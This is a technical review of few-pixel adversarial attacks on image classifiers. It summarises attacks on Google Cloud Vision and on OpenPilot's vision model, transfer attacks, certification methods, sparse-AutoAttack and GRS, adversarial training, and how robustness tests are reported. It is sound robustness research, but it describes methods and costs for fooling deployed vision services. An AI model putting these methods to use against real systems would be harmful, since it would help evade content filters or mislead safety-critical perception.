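Researchers tried three attacks on Google Cloud Vision in 2018 and 2019. For each image, the service returned a varying number of labels from several thousand possible ones, with confidence scores that did not add up to one. A skiing photograph could be labeled both "skiing" and "ski", so each team had to decide what counted as a misclassification, and each used a different definition.

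| Attack | Reply used | What counted as success | Images | Queries per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-information attack | labels and scores | the chosen label, "dog", for a picture of skiers | one shown | not reported | not reported |
| Low-frequency boundary attack | top label only | a new top label that was not in the original list | examples | about 1,000 | not reported |
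| SimBA | labels and scores | removal of the original top three labels | 50 | up to 5,000 | 70% |

In their partial-information attack, Ilyas and colleagues started with a photograph of a dog and gradually made it look like the skiers while keeping the label "dog". They allowed each channel entry to change by up to 0.1, twice their limit for Inception-v3. One success shows that a targeted attack on the service was possible, but not how often it would work or how many queries it would need.

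*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) modifies the boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it closer to the original while checking only the label. The modified attack restricts the random changes to smooth, wave-like patterns. On an ordinary ResNet-50, this reduced the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. On Google's service, an example attack changed the top label of a dog picture from a breed to "close-up". The change was fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries, which cost $1.50, while the original boundary attack had not shrunk the change to the required size after 8,000.

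Of the three tests, only SimBA's, by Guo and colleagues, has a success rate. SimBA tried to reduce the highest score among the three original top labels. It succeeded on 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The low-frequency boundary attack succeeded on only 25% of the images with the same budget, but it had no access to the scores, so the gap doesn't show that SimBA's search method is better. The full budget cost $7.50 per image, or up to $375 for all 50. Testing one of the more expensive attacks on 50 images, at $150 per image, could have cost $7,500.

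Removing three labels can also be a weaker result than it looks. In the paper's example, the service labelled a picture of camera equipment as a weapon after the attack. But its original list already included "gun" at 61% and "weapon" at 53%, so the attack did not have to introduce a completely new interpretation of the picture.

We can't tell from these three tests how many pixels an attacker would have needed to alter to fool Google's service, because no pixel counts were reported for them. Ilyas and colleagues limited how much any entry in the image could change, and the low-frequency attack altered nearly the whole image. SimBA's pixel version comes closest to a few-pixel attack, and Guo and colleagues describe it as an L0 attack, but they give no pixel counts for the Google test.

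A live service may also process images in ways that particularly weaken few-pixel attacks. If it shrinks a photograph to a quarter of its width and height by averaging, it blends each original pixel with 15 others. A single recoloured pixel then has one-sixteenth of its original effect, whereas a smooth change across the whole picture survives almost intact. An attacker would see this effect in the replies to queries, but might need to change far more pixels than a test on the classifier alone suggests.

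### Attacks that need no queries to the target

A transfer attack avoids the query limit because the attacker does all the searching on a source model whose weights are available. Its success depends on whether the source and target models make similar mistakes.

Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai that made its adversarial images using a group of ImageNet networks. Only 18% of its targeted images also produced the intended result on Clarifai. They also mention attacks that train a substitute model on the target's replies, which use queries to train the substitute rather than to attack one particular image.

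Few-pixel changes transfer rather poorly in recent tests. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Song and Jung (2026) trained a generator, a network that produces a sparse change to a given image, to make untargeted attacks. They used a ResNet-50 as the source and ten other ImageNet classifiers as targets. During training, they adjusted the penalty for changing pixels so that the generator altered about 10% of pixels on average.

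| Attack built on ResNet-50 | Success on ResNet-50 | Mean on five other convolutional networks | Mean on five vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀, which follows the gradient for each image | 100% | 18.8% | 6.9% |
| Best generator with the adjusted penalty | 83.1% | 42.1% | 13.5% |

PGD₀ exploits details of the source model that the other networks don't share. The generator must find changes that work across many training images, so it is less effective on the source model but transfers better. Both do worse on transformers, which differ more in design from a convolutional network like ResNet.

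Even these results depend on whether the 10% pixel limit applies to the average or to each image. A generator can meet the average limit while changing many more pixels in the difficult images. Song and Jung therefore ran a stricter test that counted an image as a failure if more than 10% of its pixels changed. The best generator in that test succeeded on 15.7% of images across the ten targets. Without the strict limit, it averaged 26.7% on the same targets.

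Ten percent of a 224 × 224 image is about 5,000 pixel positions, roughly 60 times as many as EvoBA changed on an average ImageNet image. But Song and Jung allowed each colour value to change by only 10 of 255 steps, or 0.04, while EvoBA's typical change was about 0.39. Stronger changes might transfer better, so the comparison doesn't show how well an attack with 82 freely recoloured pixels would transfer. All the networks in their test had also learned the same ImageNet classes, so a commercial service with its own training data and labels would probably be harder to attack.

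A low transfer rate can still be enough for an attacker who can use any one of many images. A success rate of 15.7% means about six attempts per success, and checking each attempt takes one query, so a success costs about a cent at Google's price. An attacker who needs one particular image misclassified may have to use queries to improve a failed attempt. Lord and colleagues' attack combines transfer and queries by using a substitute model to guide its queries.

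### When the model's weights are public

For a model that anyone can download, a query budget doesn't reflect the attacker's real limits. On Ilie and colleagues' laptop, EvoBA took about 0.011 seconds per query, so 10,000 queries to a similar model would take less than two minutes. Nobody else could see or block those queries. The attacker could also compute gradients, or run several kinds of attack and keep the best result.

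Public models are also used in products, so an attacker of a commercial system doesn't always have to work through a paid service. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the vision model of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system by the company Comma.ai. With direct access to the model, they used its gradients to alter the area around the car ahead in recorded video. When that car was within 20 metres, their strongest attack caused an average error of 34 metres in the estimated distance, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise. The attack was a dense change to part of the image, not a few-pixel change, and it wasn't tested on the road.

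A budget of 10,000 queries is thus mainly a convention that makes research results comparable. An attacker of a closed service could easily afford that many, but the actual limit may be higher or lower. A determined attacker could pay for 100,000 queries on one image, while a monitored service might allow only a few dozen similar queries.

The attacks described here were all experiments by researchers, so they show that attacks on live services were possible, but not that people with something to gain use them. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter has no particular reason to change as few pixels as possible, as long as viewers can still recognise the picture. A crude, visible edit might work after a handful of attempts, without a search algorithm. A few-pixel limit makes more sense for an attacker who must leave most of the image untouched, or for a tester measuring how sensitive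 a classifier is to small local changes.

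## What does a black-box few-pixel test show about a model's robustness?

A successful few-pixel attack proves that the model fails on that image, so a test of this kind can show that a model is fragile. It can't show that a model is robust, because an unsuccessful attack proves only that this search found nothing within its limits.

Suppose an attacker may change up to k pixel positions. Let R(k) be the share of test images that the classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within that limit. An attack measures A(k), the share still correct after that particular attack, which can only be too high. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to an image alters a correct answer. The share of images with such a proof, C(k), can only be too low:

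$$C(k)\le R(k)\le A(k)$$

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right, an attack breaks 60 of those, and a proof shows that no allowed change can break 12 of the rest. The classifier's true robust accuracy is then between 12% and 30%. The other 18 images are undecided, though a better attack or proof might settle them.

The upper bound can be very loose. In *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025), an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 still classified 52% of the images correctly after 100 iterations of Square Attack, an L∞ attack, but only 15% after 1,000 iterations. The 100-iteration figure therefore overstated the network's robustness by at least 37 percentage points.

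### Proving that no few-pixel change works

A verifier has to cover every set of pixels and every colour those pixels could take. It covers the colours by bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, the range in which each unit's output must lie when the chosen pixels can take any colour. If the true class's score stays above all the others over the whole range, no recolouring of those pixels changes the predicted class.

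An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million triples, so CoVerD, an exact verifier, avoids checking them one by one. It instead checks larger sets of up to 200 pixels, chosen so that every group of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. If no recolouring of a large set changes the classification, then no t-pixel change inside that set can change it either. If the check fails, CoVerD splits the set and checks the smaller sets.

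Each check is stricter than it needs to be, since it lets all 200 pixels change when the attacker may change only t. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives a tighter bound. If three pixels can lower the result of a linear function by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55, and the attacker may change two, the old bound subtracts all three amounts (15.95), while the new one subtracts only the two largest (14.55). This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests. However, the networks in those tests were small, and the time limit was five hours per image on eight data-centre graphics processors.

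Exact verification also shows that a failed robustness proof is no more conclusive than a failed attack, because certificates can be very loose. One small network classified 70 of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and an exact verifier showed that 61 of those withstood every one-pixel change. A faster method, bound propagation over the whole image at once, could not prove this for any of the 61.

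### A classifier built to be provable

Another approach is to design the classifier so that the proof is easy. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the image's pixels among many submodels, with no pixel going to more than one. Each submodel votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. Changing one pixel can affect only one vote, and moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is safe against any change to

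$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-\tau}{2}\right\rfloor$$

pixels, where τ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 50 votes for "cat" and 23 for "dog", r is 13. After 13 changed votes "cat" still leads by 37 to 36, and a 14th would put "dog" ahead.

The submodels' median guarantee was 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on MNIST, compared with 10 on both for randomized ablation, the previous best method. Randomized ablation classifies many copies of an image, each with most of its pixels hidden at random, and counts the votes. Certifying one image can take up to 100,000 evaluations, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. The submodels' guarantee is certain, and their method is up to 3,000 times as fast. The guarantee also covers an attacker who has tampered with the same pixels in the training images.

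Randomized ablation is also a rare case where one kind of classifier has both a lower and an upper bound on its robustness. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, the median certificate on MNIST was 8 pixels, while attacks needed to change a median of 31. The true median for that classifier is somewhere between the two.

These guarantees apply only to classifiers built in the required way, so they don't help a team that has already trained an ordinary ResNet. Hammoudeh and Lowd report little or no loss of accuracy, but they compare their method with earlier certified defences, which also classify from fragments of the image. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) describes a similar trade-off on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Its classifier has better certificates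 than randomized ablation for most pixel limits, but making it robust to larger changes lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

### When gradients or scores mislead an attack

A test that uses only gradients can miss adversarial images, even when the tester has the model's weights. This happens under gradient masking, where the gradients vanish or point the search in the wrong direction.

If a classifier first rounds every colour value to the nearest of eight levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and an attack that follows it makes no progress. But changing a pixel from black to white affects the scores as much as it would without rounding, so the rounding hardly hinders a search that recolours whole pixels and compares the resulting scores. A test suite should therefore include such a search even when the tester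 has the model's weights.

Black-box attacks have a similar weakness. Suppose a developer multiplies a classifier's raw scores by 1,000 before converting them to probabilities. This doesn't change the order of the classes for any image, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But the top probability now rounds to 1 on nearly every image, so EvoBA's children all tie and the search becomes random recolouring. EvoBA's success rate would probably fall, and a tester could easily mistake the drop for robustness. An attack that uses only the predicted labels would give the same result before and after the change, so it is a useful addition to the test suite.

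### Three attacks in one test

Researchers currently measure few-pixel robustness with sparse-AutoAttack, introduced in *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024). It combines two gradient-based runs with one run of Sparse-RS, the swapping search, and an image counts as broken if any of the three breaks it. Each run can change only a limited number of pixel positions.

The gradient-based attack, sparse-PGD, keeps a colour change and a score for every pixel position. At each step it changes only the k positions with the highest scores, then uses the gradient to adjust both the colours and the scores. If the chosen positions stay the same for three consecutive steps, it starts again with random scores. The attack has two runs. One adjusts colours only at the positions in use, which refines the current choice. The other adjusts colours everywhere, so that a position already has a sensible colour when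 it enters the set. Both runs accept the new image at every step, even if it is further from fooling the classifier.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran all three on 13 CIFAR-10 configurations (12 networks, one of them at two pixel limits) and five ImageNet networks, with 10,000 steps or queries each. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for some of these, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last column is GRS, the study's own attack.

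| Network | Positions | Better sparse-PGD run | Sparse-RS | All three | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
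| ImageNet, L∞-trained transformer | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

sAT and sTRADES are networks trained on images that sparse-PGD had attacked. Across its two runs, sparse-PGD left 75% to 84% of the images correctly classified by these networks, while Sparse-RS left 35% to 61%. A tester who used only gradient-based attacks would have reported a robust accuracy of 75% for sAT, when the true value is less than half that.

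On these two networks, the gradient's ranking of which pixel to change next was negatively correlated with the true effects (rank correlations of −0.24 and −0.17). Its choice of colour for each pixel was about as good as chance. It picked the best of the eight corner colours in 13% and 11% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. A likely explanation is that training made the networks resistant to sparse-PGD in particular.

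The order reverses on the ImageNet transformer. Sparse-RS left 40.3% of images unbroken and sparse-PGD left 30.5%, so a tester with only black-box access would have overestimated this network's robustness by at least 9.8 percentage points. Relying on one kind of attack is risky because the tester can't know beforehand which will be more effective against a given model.

Even the combined figures are only upper bounds on robustness. On the transformer, 28.4% of the images withstood the three attacks together and 26.4% withstood GRS, but only 23.4% withstood all four.

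### Let the gradient propose and the replies decide

GRS, short for gradient-guided random search, tries to get the benefit of both kinds of attack in one run. It starts from a bound on how wrong the gradient can be about a single pixel. Let v be the change to the pixel's three colour values, g the gradient of the margin there, and λ a limit on how quickly that gradient changes as the colour changes. The true change Δm in the margin then satisfies

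$$|\Delta m-\langle g,v\rangle|\le\frac{\lambda}{2}\|v\|_2^2$$

Completely recolouring a pixel can make the squared length of v as large as 3. Changing each colour channel by 4/255, a common L∞ limit on ImageNet, gives a squared length of 0.00074, about 4,000 times smaller. The gradient can therefore be a good guide for an L∞ attack and a poor one for a few-pixel attack on the same model.

GRS keeps a set of k changed positions, as Sparse-RS does, and repeats these steps:

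1. Use the gradient to score every unchanged position by how much recolouring it should lower the margin, and every changed one by how much it seems to contribute.
2. Draw some positions to add and some to restore, favouring those with good scores.
3. Give each new position the corner colour that the gradient suggests.
4. Run the model on the result, and keep it only if the margin has really fallen.
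5. After a rejected proposal, leave its positions out of the draw until the attack accepts another one.

Suppose a pixel has the colour (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) and the margin's gradient there is (−2, 1, 0.5). Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Setting green and blue to 0 should lower it by another 0.2 and 0.25. The score is the total, 1.25, and the new colour would be pure red.

The draw in step 2 follows the scores only loosely when it adds positions. A position scoring two standard deviations above average is about 1.6 times as likely to be added as an average one. When the attack restores positions, the same advantage makes a position 7.4 times as likely to be restored. The draw relies less on the scores for additions because, on the ImageNet networks, the gradient was much better at identifying useless pixels than helpful new ones. On the four defended networks, its rank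 correlation with the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for pixels already in the set and only 0.06 to 0.12 for candidates. On two of these networks, the highest-scoring candidates left the attack slightly worse off on average.

Each GRS step uses the model's output and its gradient. If we count a gradient as two runs of the model, GRS uses the equivalent of 30,000 runs per image and sparse-AutoAttack up to 70,000. On one GPU, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the three attacks in sparse-AutoAttack took 527 to 699 seconds when each ran on every image.

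GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack in eight of the 18 main tests and significantly weaker in one, on the L2-trained network in the table. The other nine showed no significant difference. GRS is a good replacement when time is short, but running both breaks more images than either alone.

Greedy acceptance (step 4) matters far more than any other part of GRS. When GRS accepted every proposal instead, it did worse on all ten networks tested, including the defended ones. The largest loss was on sTRADES, where the share of images left unbroken rose from 58.0% to 87.2%. An earlier version of GRS lost only 0.5 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 when it ignored the gradient's ranking of positions, and 0.9 to 2.5 points when it used random corner colours.

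This is encouraging for black-box testing, because an attacker who sees only the model's outputs can also use greedy acceptance. EvoBA doesn't use it, which hardly matters on undefended models because the search succeeds so quickly. It could matter a great deal on a model like sTRADES, where most changes don't help, but Ilie and colleagues didn't test such a model.

### Training against few-pixel attacks

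In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training images and teaches the model to classify the results correctly. With model weights θ, loss L and N training images, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_0\le k}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i)$$

where the limit k here counts pixel positions. The inner maximum is the attack, which has to run again for every batch of images, so a slow attack makes training impractical. Croce and Hein used PGD₀ in 2019, but Zhong and Liu find that models trained this way do poorly against stronger few-pixel attacks. Their own sparse-PGD does better with a small number of steps. It produced sAT, and also sTRADES, which uses a training method that balances accuracy on clean images against consistent answers under attack.

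The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of four CIFAR-10 networks from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* under sparse-AutoAttack as the attacker is allowed to change more pixels.

| Positions | Undefended | L∞-trained | L2-trained | sAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 44.3 | 59.7 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 31.3 | 59.2 |
| 15 | not reported | 10.8 | 13.2 | 47.2 |
| 20 | not reported | 6.3 | 4.7 | 35.2 |
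| 30 | not reported | 0.7 | 0.0 | 19.5 |

Training against few-pixel attacks works. sAT withstands 10 changed pixels on more than half of the images, while the undefended network does so on almost none. But sAT was trained against an attack that could change 120 pixels, and the full test still breaks most of the images by changing only 30. Sparse-PGD alone, with the same limit, fails on at least 72% of the images, so the network has learned to resist that attack much better than it resists few-pixel changes in general.

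Making a model more robust can lower its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered images. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Its method smooths the training loss so that it changes less abruptly as the model learns.

| Training | Clean accuracy | After sparse-AutoAttack |
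|---|---|---|
| sAT | 67.0% | 41.6% |
| sAT with smoothing | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| sTRADES | 70.9% | 50.2% |
| sTRADES with smoothing | 63.8% | 55.3% |

Adding smoothing to sAT lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points and raises accuracy under attack by 11.2, which seems worthwhile. With sTRADES, clean accuracy falls by 7.1 points and accuracy under attack rises by only 5.1. Adding smoothing to sTRADES would probably be a net loss for a system that is rarely attacked.

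Developers can save time by training against a one-step attack, but this risks catastrophic overfitting, where the model learns to resist that weak attack while remaining vulnerable to others. If they then test the model with the same attack, it will score very well despite this vulnerability.

### Why robustness to few pixels doesn't carry over to other norms

A few-pixel limit and an L∞ limit allow almost entirely different changes. Take a linear classifier that gives the same weight w to each of the 150,528 entries in an ImageNet picture. Recolouring 50 pixels moves its score by at most 150w, whereas changing every entry by 4/255 can move it by about 2,361w. If the margin is 1,000w, no 50-pixel change can fool this classifier, but a barely visible change to every entry can. That change has an L2 size of 6.1, about the same as EvoBA's average on ImageNet, so passing the few-pixel test gives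 no assurance of robustness under an L2 limit either.

If a classifier puts all its weight on one entry, recolouring a single pixel can move its score across the full range, but a change of 4/255 moves it by less than 2% of the range.

Robustness from L∞ and L2 training transfers only partly to few-pixel attacks. It helps against five changed pixels, but almost none remains at 30. On ImageNet, both Oe and colleagues and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the same L∞-trained ResNet-50. It classified 49.8% of images correctly after Oe and colleagues' own L∞ attack, with changes of up to 4/255, but only 7.6% after sparse-AutoAttack with 50 positions. The gap is somewhat exaggerated, because the L∞ attack was limited to 1,000 iterations and used no gradients.

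L2 certificates also give weak guarantees against few-pixel attacks. Completely recolouring five pixels can produce a change with an L2 size of √15 ≈ 3.9, so an L2 certificate covers five pixels only if it guarantees the prediction for every change up to that size, including changes spread across the whole image. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compares a certificate designed for L0 with a converted L2 certificate on ImageNet. The L0 certificate guaranteed that the true class would stay among the top three after any five-pixel change on 69.2% of images, compared with 9.0% for the converted L2 certificate.

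### EvoBA as a quick check during development

Ilie and colleagues propose that developers use EvoBA as part of a small set of attacks, alongside SimBA for L2 and DeepSearch for L∞. EvoBA needs only the model's prediction function and some labelled images. They argue that theoretical guarantees cover few kinds of model, scale badly and require full access to the model. This is still largely true of exact verification.

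EvoBA's 100% success rate on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images shows that the ResNet-50 it attacked has zero robust accuracy on that sample when an attacker can change 100 channel entries, or about 33 pixel positions. No later or stronger attack can overturn this. But almost any undefended classifier would probably give the same result, since changing ten positions is enough to make the undefended CIFAR-10 network in the newer study misclassify nearly every image. With such a generous limit, the test can't distinguish a fairly fragile model from an extremely fragile one.

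A developer can record how many positions EvoBA had changed at each success and, without extra queries, calculate the share of images attacked successfully with at most two, five or ten changed positions. These shares are lower bounds on the model's failures at each limit, because EvoBA keeps pixel changes that aren't necessary for success.

Suppose EvoBA breaks 30% of images by changing at most five pixels on one version of a model, and 60% on the next. The new version definitely fails on at least 60% of the images. It is probably worse than the old one, but the old version might fail on just as many if EvoBA missed some of its failures. If the rate falls from 60% to 30% instead, there is more reason to doubt that the new version is better, because it may only be harder for EvoBA to search.

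A low success rate calls for further tests, most of them cheap:

- Look at the curve of successes against queries. If it is still rising at the end, the budget was too small.
- Check which limit ended the failed runs. If it was the pixel limit, more queries alone won't help.
- Remove the pixel limit. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that no classifier withstands arbitrary changes to the whole image, since it would then have to give every image the same answer. If the attack still fails, the problem lies in the search or in the scores it reads.
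- Run Sparse-RS and a label-only attack on the images that survived, and a gradient-guided attack if the weights are available.

A model that still has a high robust accuracy after all these steps is probably more robust than one that fails at the first. The measured figure is still an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and the developer should describe it as one.

### What a test report should state

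Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark partly because researchers were testing new attacks on different models and data sets, which made progress hard to judge. They found that images far from a classifier's decision boundary take more queries to attack, and that newer networks such as vision transformers resist query-based attacks better than ResNet-50. A query count therefore means little without knowing which images and network were tested.

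A useful report of a few-pixel test gives at least the following:

- the attack, its settings and the number of random runs
- what each reply contained, whether all the scores, only the top one or just a label
- the query budget and the pixel limit
- whether the limit counts pixel positions or channel entries
- the number of images, and how the tester chose them
- the share of images broken as a function of the number of queries

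Researchers also need to state how they define success. Oe and colleagues use the percentage of all images that the model misclassifies after the attack, which includes images it already misclassified without one. Suppose a model classifies 76 of 100 images correctly and an attack breaks 38 of those. The usual success rate is 38/76, or 50%, but Oe and colleagues' definition gives (24 + 38)/100, or 62%.

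It is also worth running every reported success through the model again to check that the answer is still wrong, the number of changed pixels is within the limit and every colour is valid. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does this for all its attacks. It also chose its settings on images left out of the final evaluation, since tuning an attack on the test images would make it look stronger than it is.

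Comparisons between two attacks, or two models, are much more precise when both are tested on the same images. On the ImageNet transformer, GRS left 26.4% of 1,000 images unbroken and sparse-AutoAttack left 28.4%. If the attacks had been tested on separate samples of that size, this two-point gap would be about one standard error and could easily be chance. But they were tested on the same images, and GRS alone broke 50 while sparse-AutoAttack alone broke 30. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would occur only about one time in 30.

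A report of an EvoBA test can give the essentials in a few lines, as in this hypothetical example: "We ran EvoBA(1,30) once on each of 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, reading the model's top class and its probability. With at most 10 pixel positions and 301 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 812 images. The success rate was still rising at these limits, so robust accuracy on these images is at most 18.8% and probably lower."
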